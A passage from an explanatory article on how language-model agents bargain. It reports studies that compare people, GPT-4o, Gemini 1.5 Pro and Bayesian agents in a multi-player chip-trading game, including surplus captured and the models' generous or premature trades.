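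Disclosing exact values did harm in direct negotiation but helped with the mediator, so an evaluator who tested only one of these designs would miss the opposite effect in the other. Erdogan and colleagues point out that adding the mediator changed the objective, the prompt and how the agents communicated, as well as who received the information. Because they compared two complete designs, their result doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

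### Equal totals from different mistakes

Two groups can also lose the same amount of value in different ways. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave the same trading game to 216 people, to language models and to programs written to play it. Each of the three players in a game started with ten chips of every colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player had a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for each other colour. The players took turns proposing a total of nine trades. The people received real money for their gains.

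The reference was the allocation that maximises the total value of all the players' chips without leaving any player with less value than they started with.

In the version with three colours, the people captured 59% of the possible surplus and the language models up to 62%. The specially written programs captured 74% to 80% across the versions. Each program was a *Bayesian agent*, which assigns probabilities to the others' private values, proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself, and rules out values that conflict with what the others accept or reject.

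The reference solver saw every player's private values, so part of the shortfall may have been unavoidable. But the Bayesian agents had the same information as the language models and still captured at least 74%, so at least 12 of the 38 points that the language models missed could have been captured without extra information.

The language models and the people ended with similar totals but traded differently, so the totals alone don't show whether the language models could stand in for the people. The people mostly offered about as many chips as they asked for, and other people often refused. The language models offered more than they asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and the others usually accepted. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered. Other players often refused, but the Bayesian agents still ended with the highest total, so a high rejection rate doesn't by itself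 show that value was lost.

Qian and colleagues also checked players' decisions against the opportunities that came later. People often passed up profitable trades, while the language models often committed their chips too early. For example, a player who valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10 cents accepted nine blue for nine red, gaining $1.80. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue for ten red, a gain of $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. Making the language models look ahead before they trade could help them, while people might benefit more from a calculator that flags profitable offers.

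The language models were GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. Only GPT-4o matched the people, while Gemini 1.5 Pro captured 42% to 45%. Newer models may make other mistakes; Grok 4.7, for example, signed uneven splits. Each group also contained only one kind of player. Generous offers did little to reduce the total when the other players were equally generous, but a firm whose generous agent bargained with a tougher one would probably get much less than its share.
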